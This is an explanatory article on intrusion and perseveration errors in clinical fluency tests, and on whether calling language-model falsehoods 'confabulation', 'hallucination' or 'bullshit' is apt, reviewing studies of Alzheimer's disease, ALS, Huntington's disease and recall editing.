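# Intrusion errors in list generation and confabulation in language models

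## What are fluency tests, intrusions and confabulation?

In a fluency test, a person has a short time to name as many members of a category, or words starting with a given letter, as they can. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury and disease affect thinking, use these tests widely, especially to detect dementia. The score is usually the number of correct words, but people also make errors. They may repeat a word or give one that does not belong, and psychologists call the second kind of error an intrusion. Some patients with brain damage also describe events that never happened, without meaning to mislead anyone, which clinicians call confabulation.

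Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce lists with wrong items, and since 2023 some writers have called these errors confabulation too. Whether the word fits is disputed, and depends partly on how clinicians use it and partly on how a language model produces text.

### Giving and scoring the test

The category (or semantic) version usually asks for animals. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center's *Instructions For the T–Cog Neuropsychological Battery (Form C2T)* (2025), a manual for telephone testing at American research centres, gives a typical procedure. The examiner first practises with articles of clothing, then asks the person to "tell me all the animals you can think of in one minute" and starts a timer. The examiner writes down every answer and may prompt once, if the person is silent for 15 seconds or says they have run out. Examiners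 may confirm that birds or insects count only if the person asks. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Animal Naming* form allows a hint that supplies an answer. After 15 seconds of silence, the examiner says that a dog is an animal.

In the letter (or phonemic) version, the person gets a minute for each letter. The Center's manual uses F and L. The rules exclude names of people and places, numbers, and the same word with a new ending (bake, baked). Other test batteries use other letters and categories. *The contribution of verbal delayed recall to phonemic but not semantic fluency*, a study of ageing, used F, A and S, then animals and boys' names. Examiners recorded the words in 15-second blocks, so their record shows roughly when in the minute an error came, which a total alone would not.

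Scoring an animal list mostly means counting the answers, with a few conventions. Under the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center rules, a breed and its species both count, so "dog" and "terrier" earn one point each. "Bull", "cow" and "calf" also earn one point each. Repetitions and mythical animals earn no points. The constructed list below has eight answers, including one made-up name, "fenhare".

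| Position | Answer | Class | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | valid | 1 |
| 2 | terrier | valid | 1 |
| 3 | horse | valid | 1 |
| 4 | carrot | misplaced item | 0 |
| 5 | cow | valid | 1 |
| 6 | dog | perseveration | 0 |
| 7 | fenhare | invented item | 0 |
| 8 | unicorn | invented item | 0 |

The list contains four valid items, one perseveration, one misplaced item and two invented ones, for a score of 4. A perseveration is an item, or a way of answering, that a person repeats when the task calls for something new. An intrusion is any item that does not fit the task's rule. It can be misplaced, meaning it names a real thing outside the category, or invented, meaning it names something that does not exist. "Unicorn" counts as invented under this definition, although the speaker did not make it up and may have misjudged what the examiner would accept. "Fenhare" is more troubling because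 the speaker could not have learned it anywhere.

Clinical scoring seldom separates the two. In *Evaluation of Error Production in Animal Fluency*, Itaguchi, Castro-Chavira and colleagues (2022) define an intrusion as any answer outside the category and a perseveration as any word repeated within the minute. By these definitions, the list above has three intrusions and one perseveration. They add that most studies use errors only to calculate the number of correct words, so a person who said "dog, terrier, horse, cow" and then fell silent would get the same 4. The use of "intrusion" also differs between the two versions of the test. In letter fluency, *Cognitive compensatory mechanisms in normal aging* counts proper nouns, numbers and derived words as intrusions, whereas the Coordinating Center's examiners count them as rule violations, in the same total as non-words and words that begin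 with the wrong letter. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking the scoring rules.

The examiner also has to decide whether an unfamiliar answer is real. Under the Center's rules, the examiner checks letter words and unfamiliar vegetables in a dictionary. The animal rules include no such check, presumably because people rarely name an animal in a one-minute test that the examiner has never heard of. If a language model were asked for two hundred beetles, someone would have to check whether the names were real.

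### What clinicians mean by confabulation

The English verb "confabulate" first meant to chat. It comes from the Latin *confabulari*, to talk together, which comes from *fabula*, a story. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, date the verb's frequent use in psychiatry to the turn of the twentieth century, following the historian Germán Berrios.

Definitions of confabulation vary. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the philosopher Bernecker (2017) collects several from the clinical literature and finds that most require a false statement made without intent to deceive. Patients are also unaware that they are confabulating and believe the false memory is accurate. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has no formal definition but mentions "the recitation of imaginary events to fill in gaps in memory". Confabulation is best known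 as a symptom of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking, but it also occurs in other conditions and sometimes in healthy people.

Bernecker thinks the usual definition is wrong to require that confabulations be false. A patient who has lost all access to the facts of his own life might, when asked his age, give the right number by chance without remembering it. Bernecker instead distinguishes confabulation from remembering by its cause. When people remember, what they seem to recall depends on what they earlier experienced or learned, so a different past would have led to a different answer. Confabulation lacks this dependence.

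Clinicians have not settled on this account, but the problem behind it affects anyone who scores lists. Suppose a person who cannot think of any more birds puts "striped" in front of "owl" to fill the time. The striped owl is a real bird that lives in South America, so the answer earns a point. The count of valid items thus includes some lucky guesses, which a scorer cannot identify from the list alone.

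Intrusions and confabulation overlap but are not the same. In a classification that Bernecker reports, the neurologist Armin Schnider treats intrusions in memory tests as one of four kinds of confabulation, but he means distortions in recalling a story that the patient has just heard. In a fluency test, the person has no such material to recall and draws instead on general knowledge, which psychologists call semantic memory. "Carrot" is also an intrusion in a list of animals regardless of what the speaker was thinking, whereas calling it a confabulation makes a claim about what the speaker believed and intended.

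### How a language model produces a list

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas, 2024) describes both the prompt and the output so far as conditions on what follows. Once the model has written an invented item, it computes the next item from text that includes the invented one.

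There are two common ways to pick. Greedy choice takes the most probable token every time, and so in principle gives the same list on every run. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

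In a simplified example, a list so far reads "dog, cat" and has only three possible continuations: "cow" with a score of 2, "goat" with a score of 1, and the end of the list with a score of 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, 87, 12 and 2 per cent at 0.5, and 51, 31 and 19 per cent at 2. Greedy choice would give "cow" at all three temperatures.

The third option in the example is real in these systems. The vocabulary contains an end-of-sequence token, which has no text of its own, and the output stops when the program picks it. In this basic procedure, ending the list competes with adding another item, and no separate step checks whether the model has any valid items left. Changing the temperature can therefore alter a list's length as well as its contents, so anyone comparing lists from two models needs to know the settings of both.

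How a model responds also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it might follow the request "Name as many animals as you can" with another exam question in the same style. The chatbots that most people use are instruction-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further to do what users ask, often using human ratings. Unless a system can search the web or a database, everything it lists comes from its trained weights. Researchers call what it can produce this way parametric knowledge.

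### The quarrel over "hallucination" and "confabulation"

False statements from language models are commonly called "hallucinations". In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken, and critics point out that a chatbot perceives nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) still uses the word for plausible falsehoods, but notes that they differ "fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". In one of its examples, from May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked the same question about a date three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

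"Confabulation" seems closer to a case like that. The technology journalist Benj Edwards argued for the word in 2023 because the program fills a gap with something plausible, without any intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for the word's popularity: it does not imply that the machine has sensations, it is less hurtful to people with mental illness and does not suggest malice, and it covers ordinary lapses of healthy memory as well as disease.

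They also present their own evidence that false answers read more like stories than true ones do. They used a text classifier to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a passage was a story. In one collection of dialogues, false answers averaged 0.62 and true ones 0.52, but the answers that annotators had marked as false came from people. In the largest set of ChatGPT output they used, the averages were 0.655 for false answers and 0.638 for true ones. This is weak evidence that chatbots resemble people telling stories, and it has little bearing on a list of animals, which is not a story.

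Pantsar and Fabry reject both words. They argue that a metaphor helps only if its source is clear in itself and similar enough to what it is meant to explain. "Confabulation" has too many meanings to be clear. If it means only false memories of one's own past, it is not similar enough to what chatbots do, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that confabulation helps people make sense of themselves and their lives in conversation with others, and they see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

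The argument about personal memory is sound, but it does not apply to the fluency test, which draws on knowledge of what animals exist rather than memories of meeting them. The point about purpose is harder to answer. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater added the objection that "confabulation" suggests something special happens when the output is false, whereas a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. They are right about the procedure, but the calculations inside a model may still differ between an item that was in its training data and one that was not, and only experiments can settle that.

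Meanwhile, the word "confabulation" has picked up conflicting technical senses. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, uses it for fluent, plausible text that contains a subtle mistake, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a wrong answer that persists whatever one changes at the time of use. It contrasts this with a "semantic illusion", an error that occurs although the relevant information is present. For example, people who know that Noah built the ark answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. The mistake about mitochondria could be a confabulation by the first paper's definition and a semantic illusion by the second's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) records another term, "AI mirage", proposed by Mills and Angell, which would place the illusion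 in the user.

None of this affects the terms "misplaced item" and "invented item", which describe how an answer relates to a rule and to the world, so "fenhare" is an invented item whether a patient or a program produced it.

### Sincere, deceptive and indifferent speech

Speakers are sincere when they say what they think is true, and deceptive when they say what they think is false in order to be believed. A sincere statement can still be false, as a confabulating patient's usually is, and a badly informed liar may tell the truth by accident.

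The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility in his essay *On Bullshit*. *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains that, in Frankfurt's view, a liar must keep track of the truth in order to conceal it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and cares about the impression he makes. All three kinds of speaker could say "fenhare" in a fluency test, and their answers would look the same on the score sheet. A patient might believe the animal exists. A second person might know it doesn't and hope the examiner will credit it. A third might say whatever sounds like an animal until the minute is up, without caring whether it exists.

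Hicks, Humphries and Slater placed ChatGPT in the third group. They call it soft bullshit when a speaker is indifferent to truth but does not try to mislead anyone about that indifference, and hard bullshit when the speaker does try. Their case for the soft kind is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has any, its design suggests that it intends to produce text that looks human, not to convey truths.

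The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because a stone has no intention to convey truths either. They answer that a stone does not produce sentences that look like assertions. This keeps the label, but "indifferent" now describes the text and how it was produced rather than anyone's attitude. *The Polite Liar* accepts that result and speaks of "bullshit without bullshitter". *Chatbot apologies* (2025) links the charge to the view that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions at all, in which case they could be neither sincere nor deceptive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent to truth a given model is. If indifference can be measured in degrees, it is a finding about particular models and does not follow from how all of them work.

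Neuropsychologists have learned from wrong answers by categorizing them and noting when in a list they occur. One question is how much of what they learned applies to lists that a language model produces. Another is what it could mean to call such a list sincere, when the model may have no beliefs for its words to match.

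## What do wrong answers in fluency tests reveal about patients?

Healthy people make few errors in fluency tests. When Itaguchi and colleagues gave the one-minute animal test to 24 young Norwegians, the group averaged 20.6 valid words, with about one repetition for every two people and no intrusions. Even patients seldom average much more than one repetition or one intrusion per list. Neuropsychologists study these errors because many different diseases reduce the number of valid words, so a low score indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

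### Early intrusions and late repetitions in Alzheimer's disease

The Norwegian study also included 23 healthy older adults and 19 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The patients averaged 12.9 valid words, against 18.8 for the healthy older adults. They also averaged 0.95 intrusions, against 0.09, and 1.26 repetitions, against 0.87. The difference in repetitions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), so of the two types of error, only intrusions were clearly more common in the patients.

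Itaguchi and colleagues timed every answer from a recording and found that the patients' intrusions and perseverations came at different points. In the first 15 seconds, intrusions made up 9.5 per cent of their answers. In the last 15 seconds, the patients gave fewer than two answers on average, and 31 per cent of those were perseverations. Healthy older people made few perseverations, spread over the whole minute. The researchers think that patients start by searching a damaged store of knowledge with poor judgement about what fits, and later lose track of what they have said. Another, simpler reason for the late perseverations is that a person who has just started has almost nothing to repeat.

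The evidence for an early burst of intrusions comes from very few people. The patients made 18 intrusions in all, about nine of them in the first 15 seconds, so about half came later, although the authors write as if intrusions were confined to the opening. Only two patients made enough intrusions for the team to measure the time between them. If every other patient made at most one, the published mean and standard deviation imply that those two made 11 or 12 of the 18, and that more than half of the patients made none. This is weak evidence for the authors' view that intrusions are a distinctive mark of mild Alzheimer's disease. Two healthy older adults also made one each, "kemse" and "lojør", which the researchers could not identify as words. They look invented, though a mumbled or dialect word would look the same on a score sheet.

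The team also scanned the participants' brains to see whether errors were associated with damage to three bundles of nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes to other regions. The scans measured how freely water moves through the tissue, which tends to increase as fibres degenerate. Ten patients with at least one error showed more of this movement in all three bundles, mainly on the left, than 14 healthy older people who had also made errors. But that comparison mixes the effect of errors with the effect of the disease. Comparing patients with each other is more informative, and there the team found a difference in only one bundle, the frontal aslant tract. In the paper's rounded averages, the patients who made fewer errors even had the higher value. Among the healthy people, those without errors seemed to have more damaged fibres. The team concedes that the differences between patients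 and healthy people could be a coincidence, and the study provides little evidence that frontal damage causes the errors.

### Broken rules in ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Many patients speak slowly, so a short list may reflect weak muscles rather than difficulty searching for words. Wrong answers are useful here because muscle weakness does not cause them. In *Intrusion errors during verbal fluency task in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Perez, Amayra and colleagues (2020) tested 42 patients and 42 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Each person had two minutes to list words for each of the letters P, M and R, and two minutes to list animals.

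Patients gave a median of 52.5 words for the three letters and 25 animals, compared with 68 and 30.5 in the healthy group. The groups did not differ in perseverations, and they differed in intrusions only in the letter test (p = 0.002). This was the only group difference that met the paper's stated threshold of 0.005. The median number of intrusions was zero in both groups, so at least half of the patients made none, and the difference came from a minority who made several.

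Perez and colleagues then built a statistical model to tell patients from healthy people. The final model used two measures, the letter score and letter intrusions, and classified 70 per cent of the 84 people correctly, compared with about half by guessing. They report that intrusions separated the two groups best. They tested the model on the same people they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

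The finding may be limited to the letter test because of that test's rules. The researchers counted as an intrusion any proper noun or any word with the wrong first letter. A patient who answers "Pedro" has found a word that starts with P but has broken the rule against names. To avoid the error, the patient has to keep the rule in mind and reject a word that otherwise fits. Perez and colleagues argue that this takes more mental control than not repeating oneself, which comes naturally. The animal test had no comparable rule. The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that people had three letter trials and only one animal trial, and so had more time to make mistakes in the letter test.

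A separate test of mental control would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study did not include one. The number of intrusions did not rise steadily with the severity of behavioural symptoms. The median was 2 in the seven patients with mild changes in behaviour, 0 in the 23 with moderate changes and 0.5 in the six with severe changes.

### Repeated words before dementia

If errors appear before a diagnosis, they could serve as a warning. *Qualitative Verbal Fluency Components as Prognostic Factors for Developing Alzheimer's Dementia* (Liampas, Folia and colleagues, 2022) tested this in HELIAD, a study of people aged 65 and over in two Greek municipalities. It followed 955 people whose thinking was normal at the start. Each had a minute to name objects and another to name words beginning with the letter alpha. About three years later, 34 had dementia, usually of the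 Alzheimer's type, and 160 had mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline short of dementia.

Each additional perseveration in the list of objects was associated with a 52 per cent higher risk of dementia (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 101 per cent), after adjusting for age, sex, education, occupation, social position and score on a short general test of thinking. People with two or more perseverations accounted for much of the extra risk. Intrusions in the same list did not predict dementia.

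The 52 per cent is a relative increase. About 3.6 per cent of the whole group developed dementia, so for someone at that average risk, one more perseveration would mean a risk of roughly 5.4 per cent. People who later developed dementia had repeated 0.71 words on average and the others 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the link appeared only after statistical adjustments. These did not include the number of valid words, so the study does not show whether counting perseverations gives a doctor more information than the ordinary score. Among 118 people who had mild cognitive impairment from the start, perseverations did not predict dementia.

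Other cohorts support the link. In *Recurrent perseverations on semantic verbal fluency tasks as an early marker*, Pakhomov, Eberly and Knopman (2018) followed 1,269 cognitively normal people in Minnesota, whose average age was 79, and also connected repeated words with later impairment. Liampas and colleagues cite a French cohort in which repetitions rose steeply about two years before the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Repeated words have better support than intrusions as an early warning, although in the Norwegian study it was intrusions that distinguished people who already had the disease.

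### Healthy baselines

An error count means little without a count from healthy people who took the same test. In *Semantic, phonologic, and verb fluency in Huntington's disease*, Azambuja, Haddad and colleagues (2007) tested 26 patients and 26 healthy people in Brazil. Huntington's is an inherited disorder that damages circuits linking the frontal lobes with deeper parts of the brain. Patients at the moderate stage repeated more animals than healthy people did but made no intrusions.

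The table gives averages per person for the one-minute category tests. The last column divides perseverations by valid words, because people who say fewer words have fewer to repeat.

| Study | Category | Group | Valid words | Intrusions | Perseverations | Perseverations per 100 valid words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itaguchi and colleagues | animals | healthy, young | 20.6 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 2 |
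| | animals | healthy, older | 18.8 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 5 |
| | animals | mild Alzheimer's | 12.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 10 |
| Azambuja and colleagues | animals | healthy | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| | animals | mild Huntington's | 11.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| | animals | moderate Huntington's | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Liampas and colleagues | objects | no dementia later | not given | 0.62 | 0.57 | – |
| | objects | dementia later | not given | 0.35 | 0.71 | – |

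The Greek participants, all cognitively normal when tested, made several times as many intrusions as the healthy older Norwegians. This may be because "objects" is a much vaguer category than "animals", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a cloud or a tree is an object. Intrusion norms for one category do not carry over to another.

Researchers usually think that Huntington's disease disrupts the search for words more than the knowledge behind them, while Alzheimer's disease damages both. More perseverations without more intrusions would fit that view, but Azambuja and colleagues found the increase in perseverations only for animals. In the letter and verb tests, the moderate group repeated words no more than healthy people did. They also put non-words and proper names in a third class, "other", so they would not have counted "Pedro" and "fenhare" as intrusions.

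### Three kinds of perseveration

In 1984 Sandson and Albert divided perseveration into three kinds. Recurrent perseveration means repeating an earlier response when a new one is needed, like the second "dog" in an animal list. They linked it to damage at the back of the left hemisphere. Stuck-in-set perseveration means carrying on with an old task after the task has changed. If the examiner switches from animals to words beginning with F, the patient might answer "horse, sheep". They linked this kind to damage in the frontal lobes. Continuous perseveration means being unable to stop an action, such as adding loops to a drawing that should have three. They linked it to damage in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to control movement.

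D'Antonio, Trojano and colleagues (2010), in *Perseverations in Alzheimer Disease*, give an example of recurrent perseveration. They asked a patient to draw a daisy, which she did correctly. When they then asked for other things, including a boat and a man, she put a daisy inside the boat and another inside the man. To detect stuck-in-set perseveration, they had patients draw a plus sign under the word "plus", then reversed the rule and asked for a division sign there instead.

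All 25 patients in the study, who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, showed recurrent perseveration, and three-quarters also showed the other two kinds. Stuck-in-set errors were associated with poor scores on letter fluency and on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. That fits a frontal cause, since both tests require people to hold back an obvious response. However, the study had no healthy comparison group, and 44 per cent of the patients also made repetitions that fit none of the three kinds.

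Pekkala, Albert and colleagues (2008), in *Perseveration in Alzheimer's Disease*, gave a category fluency test to 30 healthy people, 20 patients with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. Recurrent and continuous perseverations were already present in the mild group, while stuck-in-set perseverations appeared only in the moderate group. This order suggests that the disease reaches different brain systems at different times, although this is an inference from the errors.

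Stuck-in-set errors also make perseverations hard to distinguish from intrusions. An examiner who hears "horse" in a list of F words will mark it as a word with the wrong letter. But the patient may still be naming animals from the previous task, and only someone who knows what that task was could tell.

### Clustering and switching

People seldom name animals in random order. They tend to give a run of related ones, such as farm animals, and then move to another group. Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur (1997), in *Clustering and Switching as Two Components of Verbal Fluency*, turned this habit into two scores. One is the average size of a cluster, a run of related words, and the other is the number of switches from one run to the next. Take this list:

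cow, pig, sheep, lion, zebra, trout, goat, cow

The list has four runs, with three switches between them: three farm animals, two African animals, one fish, and two farm animals again. Under Troyer's rules, the scorer counts cluster size from the second word of each run, so the sizes are 2, 1, 0 and 1, and their average is 1. The scorer includes errors in these counts because even a repeated "cow" shows which category the speaker was searching.

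Liampas and colleagues instead required at least three related words for a cluster, or two with a very strong association. They calculated switches as the total number of words, minus those in clusters, plus the number of clusters. If all eight words count towards the total and "lion, zebra" is not a strong pair, the same list has one cluster and 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 switches, twice as many as under Troyer's rules.

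Researchers commonly treat cluster size as a measure of stored knowledge, which depends on the temporal lobes, and switching as a measure of flexible search, which depends on the frontal lobes. If so, patients with Alzheimer's disease should have small clusters and patients with frontal damage should switch less, but the evidence is mixed. *Cortical and subcortical influences on clustering and switching* reports smaller semantic clusters and fewer switches in patients with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease with dementia, and Huntington's disease, so the two scores did not distinguish the diseases. *Moving in Semantic Space in Prodromal and Very Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Saranpää, Kivisaari and colleagues, 2022) notes that some studies of early Alzheimer's disease found smaller clusters or less switching than in healthy people, while others found no difference.

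Their own data suggest one reason for the disagreement. They tested 42 healthy people, 24 with mild cognitive impairment and 18 with very early Alzheimer's disease. People who switched more also named more animals, with a correlation of 0.65, but the correlation dropped to −0.01 when the researchers divided switches by the number of words. A low switching score may therefore only reflect a short list. A better measure was the number of times a person returned to a group of animals they had already visited, adjusted for list length. It helped identify the patients with Alzheimer's disease even after the researchers controlled for the number of words.

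### Forgetting a word or failing to hold it back

A repeated word has two main explanations. The speaker may have forgotten saying it, which would be a failure of working memory, the short-term memory that keeps track of a task in progress. Or the word may come to mind again and the speaker may fail to suppress it. Researchers can test these explanations by measuring the lag, which is the number of words between the first mention and the repetition. Failed suppression should produce repetitions mostly at short lags, while the word is still active, whereas forgetting should produce them mainly at long lags.

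In *Perseverations in Alzheimer's disease*, Miozzo, Fischer-Baum and Caccappolo-van Vliet (2013) made a similar comparison with 392 patients. They tested whether patients repeat words because working memory fails or because they have difficulty retrieving words. Retrieval difficulty also predicts fewer repetitions at longer lags. The lags were longer than chance would produce. Short lags are more likely by chance because a list of 15 words has 14 pairs of neighbouring positions but only one pair 14 places apart. Miozzo and colleagues concluded that most repetitions come from a fault in the part of working memory that monitors what one has said.

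The Norwegian study found that young people, healthy older people and patients all repeated themselves after similar intervals, on average 22 to 24 seconds, with six to eight other words in between. The comparison included only 31 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. This limited evidence suggests that the patients had an ordinary kind of lapse more often, rather than a new kind of fault.

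Dubey, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Switching and its Impact on Perseveration in a Verbal Fluency Task*, examined where the first repetition occurred in lists from 60 cognitively healthy people, 30 people with mild cognitive impairment that affected memory, and 30 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia. In all three groups, the first repetition tended to follow a return to an earlier subcategory, as the second "cow" does in the list above. Repetitions within a single run were rare. People with dementia made fewer switches and returns before repeating a word than people with mild impairment, who made fewer than healthy people. The researchers suggest that speakers suppress the words they have used when they leave a subcategory, and that returning to it can reactivate those words.

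Part of this result follows from the definitions, since anyone who says "cow" again after leaving the farm animals has returned to them. But in over half of these repetitions among healthy people and those with mild impairment, and over a third among people with dementia, the speaker had already gone back to the old group and named a new animal from it before the repetition, as with "goat" before the second "cow" in the example. This makes the researchers' explanation more plausible.

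Itaguchi and colleagues found that more than half of all perseverations fell within clusters, which seems to contradict this, but the two teams were probably measuring different things. Itaguchi's team checked whether a repeated word sat next to a related one, as the second "cow" does by following "goat", while Dubey's team checked whether the speaker had left the group and come back.

The finding about returns also weakens the argument from lags. Leaving a group and coming back takes time, so a failure to suppress old words would produce long lags too. Dubey's team concluded in a conference abstract, *Perseverations and switching during a semantic verbal fluency task* (2025), that distance from the first mention does not by itself trigger repetitions. The two explanations overlap, because speakers need some record of what they have said to know which words to hold back.

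Some evidence for failed suppression comes from a different memory task. In *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory*, patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus saw pairs of words in successive lists. After seeing "party–children" in one list and "party–basket" in the next, they answered "party" with the old word, "children", more often than healthy people did. The difference disappeared when the researchers used pictures, so the patients' trouble dropping old answers was not general.

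*Cognitive correlates of perseverations in individuals with memory impairment* (Kavé and Heinik, 2017) found that no cognitive measure accounted for the percentage of repeated words in category fluency. This fits neither explanation well. If poor working memory were the main cause, for example, patients with the worst working memory should repeat themselves the most. In a second task, abstract thinking was the best predictor, followed by working memory. Repetitions in fluency lists may be too few per person to reveal such a link, or different patients may repeat themselves for different reasons.

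### From an error to its cause

Intrusions are harder to explain than repetitions because the wrong word can't be traced to an earlier mention. A patient who says "carrot" when listing animals may no longer know what a carrot is, or may have thought of a rabbit and said a related word. If the previous test was about vegetables, the patient may still be answering that one.

Itaguchi and colleagues found some evidence that intrusions are related to the answers around them. They used a computer model that grouped words by how often they appeared together in Norwegian Wikipedia articles, and 56 per cent of the patients' intrusions fell into clusters with neighbouring answers. They infer that the patients' knowledge of how things are related was partly intact. However, they counted two neighbouring words as a cluster if each had a probability of just over 3.6 per cent of belonging to the same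 topic, which is low enough that some of the links may be accidental.

After the test, the examiner could narrow the possible explanations by asking whether a carrot is an animal. A patient who says yes has probably lost some knowledge of the category, while one who says no still has the knowledge but said the word anyway. Neither the Norwegian nor the ALS study describes asking such questions. Follow-up questions could also help with answers like "kemse", since a speaker who can describe the animal may have used a name that the examiner does not know.

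## How do people hold back wrong items and decide to stop?

A patient who says "carrot" in the animal test, despite knowing that a carrot isn't an animal, has failed to hold back a word that came to mind. To explain errors like this, psychologists often divide recall into two steps. In generation, a word comes to mind. In editing, the speaker checks the word and either says it or holds it back. An examiner hears only the words that pass this check, so a speaker whose list contains no intrusions may have thought of no wrong words or may have held several back.

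### Saying every word that comes to mind

Most research on editing uses free recall, in which people study a list of words and then say as many as they can remember, in any order. An intrusion here is any word that was not on the latest list. Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026), in *Specialized recall procedures*, put the usual rate at about 5 per cent of recalled words. They think this understates how many wrong words come to mind, because people hold some back.

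Externalized free recall reveals words that people would normally hold back. The experimenter asks people to say every word that comes to mind during the test, even if they think it was not on the list, and to press a key right after any word they believe is wrong. Suppose the list was "lamp, river, coat, bread", and a person says "river, coat, window", presses the key, and then says "lamp, apple" without pressing it. They rejected "window" but mistook "apple" for a word on the list. In an ordinary test, the same person would presumably have said "river, coat, lamp, apple".

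In a large comparison that Lohnas and colleagues describe, people said many more wrong words under these instructions than in ordinary free recall, but about as many correct ones. The number of words from earlier lists that they said without pressing the key also matched ordinary recall. This is good evidence that people edit silently in the ordinary test, because otherwise the words they rejected with the key would have appeared there too.

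People catch some intrusions more easily than others. They reject a larger share of intrusions late in their output than early in it. They are less likely to reject a word from an earlier list when it directly follows a correct answer than when it directly follows another word from an earlier list. Words from distant lists are easier to reject than words from recent ones.

One explanation is that people judge a word by its context, the thoughts and surroundings present when they studied it. Context changes gradually, so lists studied close together have similar contexts. In CMR2, a computer model of recall, each word that comes to mind brings back some of its old context. The model compares this with the context of the list it is searching for and rejects the word if the two differ too much. A word from the previous list is therefore less likely to be rejected than one from ten lists ago.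 A wrong word that comes to mind early, or straight after a correct answer, probably also has a stronger link to the right list, which would make it harder to recognise as wrong.

Externalized recall also helps to explain why some groups make more intrusions. Older adults think of more wrong words than younger adults and reject a smaller share of them. Wahlheim (2017) had younger and older adults study two lists of unrelated words and then recall the first, the second or both. Participants said everything that came to mind, marked each word as correct or incorrect, and rated their confidence in each judgement. The older adults misjudged a larger proportion of their words, and their confidence ratings distinguished less well between correct and incorrect words. The difference was greatest when they recalled only the first list, with the second still fresh in memory. An ordinary recall test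 would have shown only that older adults make more errors. Some theories attribute confabulation in patients to a more severe failure of the same kind of check.

These findings all come from studied lists, and the explanation by context may not apply to intrusions in a fluency test. "Window" is wrong only because it was not on the latest list, so to reject it a person has to remember when they met it. A person can reject "carrot" from an animal list just by knowing that a carrot is not an animal, without remembering a particular occasion. Perseverations are more like the studied-list errors, because the speaker has to remember saying "cow" to hold back a second one.

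People can keep wrong words out of a list by controlling their search as well as by editing what it produces. Healey and Wahlheim (2023), in *PEPPR*, modelled one form of this control, in which people bring back the context of the list they want before they search it. When people are asked to name animals, thinking of a farm might work similarly, since the words that then come to mind will mostly be farm animals. A list without intrusions could therefore reflect a well-aimed search as much as strict editing.

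### Why lists slow down

People asked to list animals start quickly and then slow down. Arnould, in *cumulative recall function*, an entry in a thesaurus of memory research, cites a 1944 paper by Bousfield and Sedgewick for this pattern. Psychologists usually describe it with a saturation curve:

$$n(t) = N\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of different items a person has named after $t$ seconds, $N$ is the number they would reach if they went on indefinitely, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which they approach it. With $N = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.03$ per second, a person would name 25.0 animals in the first 60 seconds and only 1.8 more in the next 15.

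| Seconds | New animals in this block | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 15–30 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| 30–45 | 4.4 | 22.2 |
| 45–60 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| 60–75 | 1.8 | 26.8 |

A simple process would produce this curve. Imagine a bag with 30 animal names in it. A person draws a name at random, says it if it is new, and puts it back. At first almost every draw gives a new name, but once the person has said 25 of the 30, five draws in six give an old one. The rate of new names is proportional to the number still unsaid:

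$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \lambda\,(N - n)$$

If the count starts at zero names, the solution to this equation is the saturation curve. In *A Rational Analysis of Memory Search Termination*, Davelaar, Yu and colleagues use the same formula for studied lists, with a short delay added before the first word. They note that if people did not put words back, they would eventually recall the whole list, but people don't recall every word.

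The bag also gives a rough estimate of how many repeats a person has to hold back in an ordinary list. With these values, the person draws 0.9 names a second, or 54 in a minute, of which about 25 are new and 29 are repeats. The healthy older Norwegians in the study by Itaguchi and colleagues let fewer than one repeat through on average. People search in clusters rather than at random, so the true number of repeats that come to mind may be quite different, but even if it were much smaller, healthy people would still be catching most of them.

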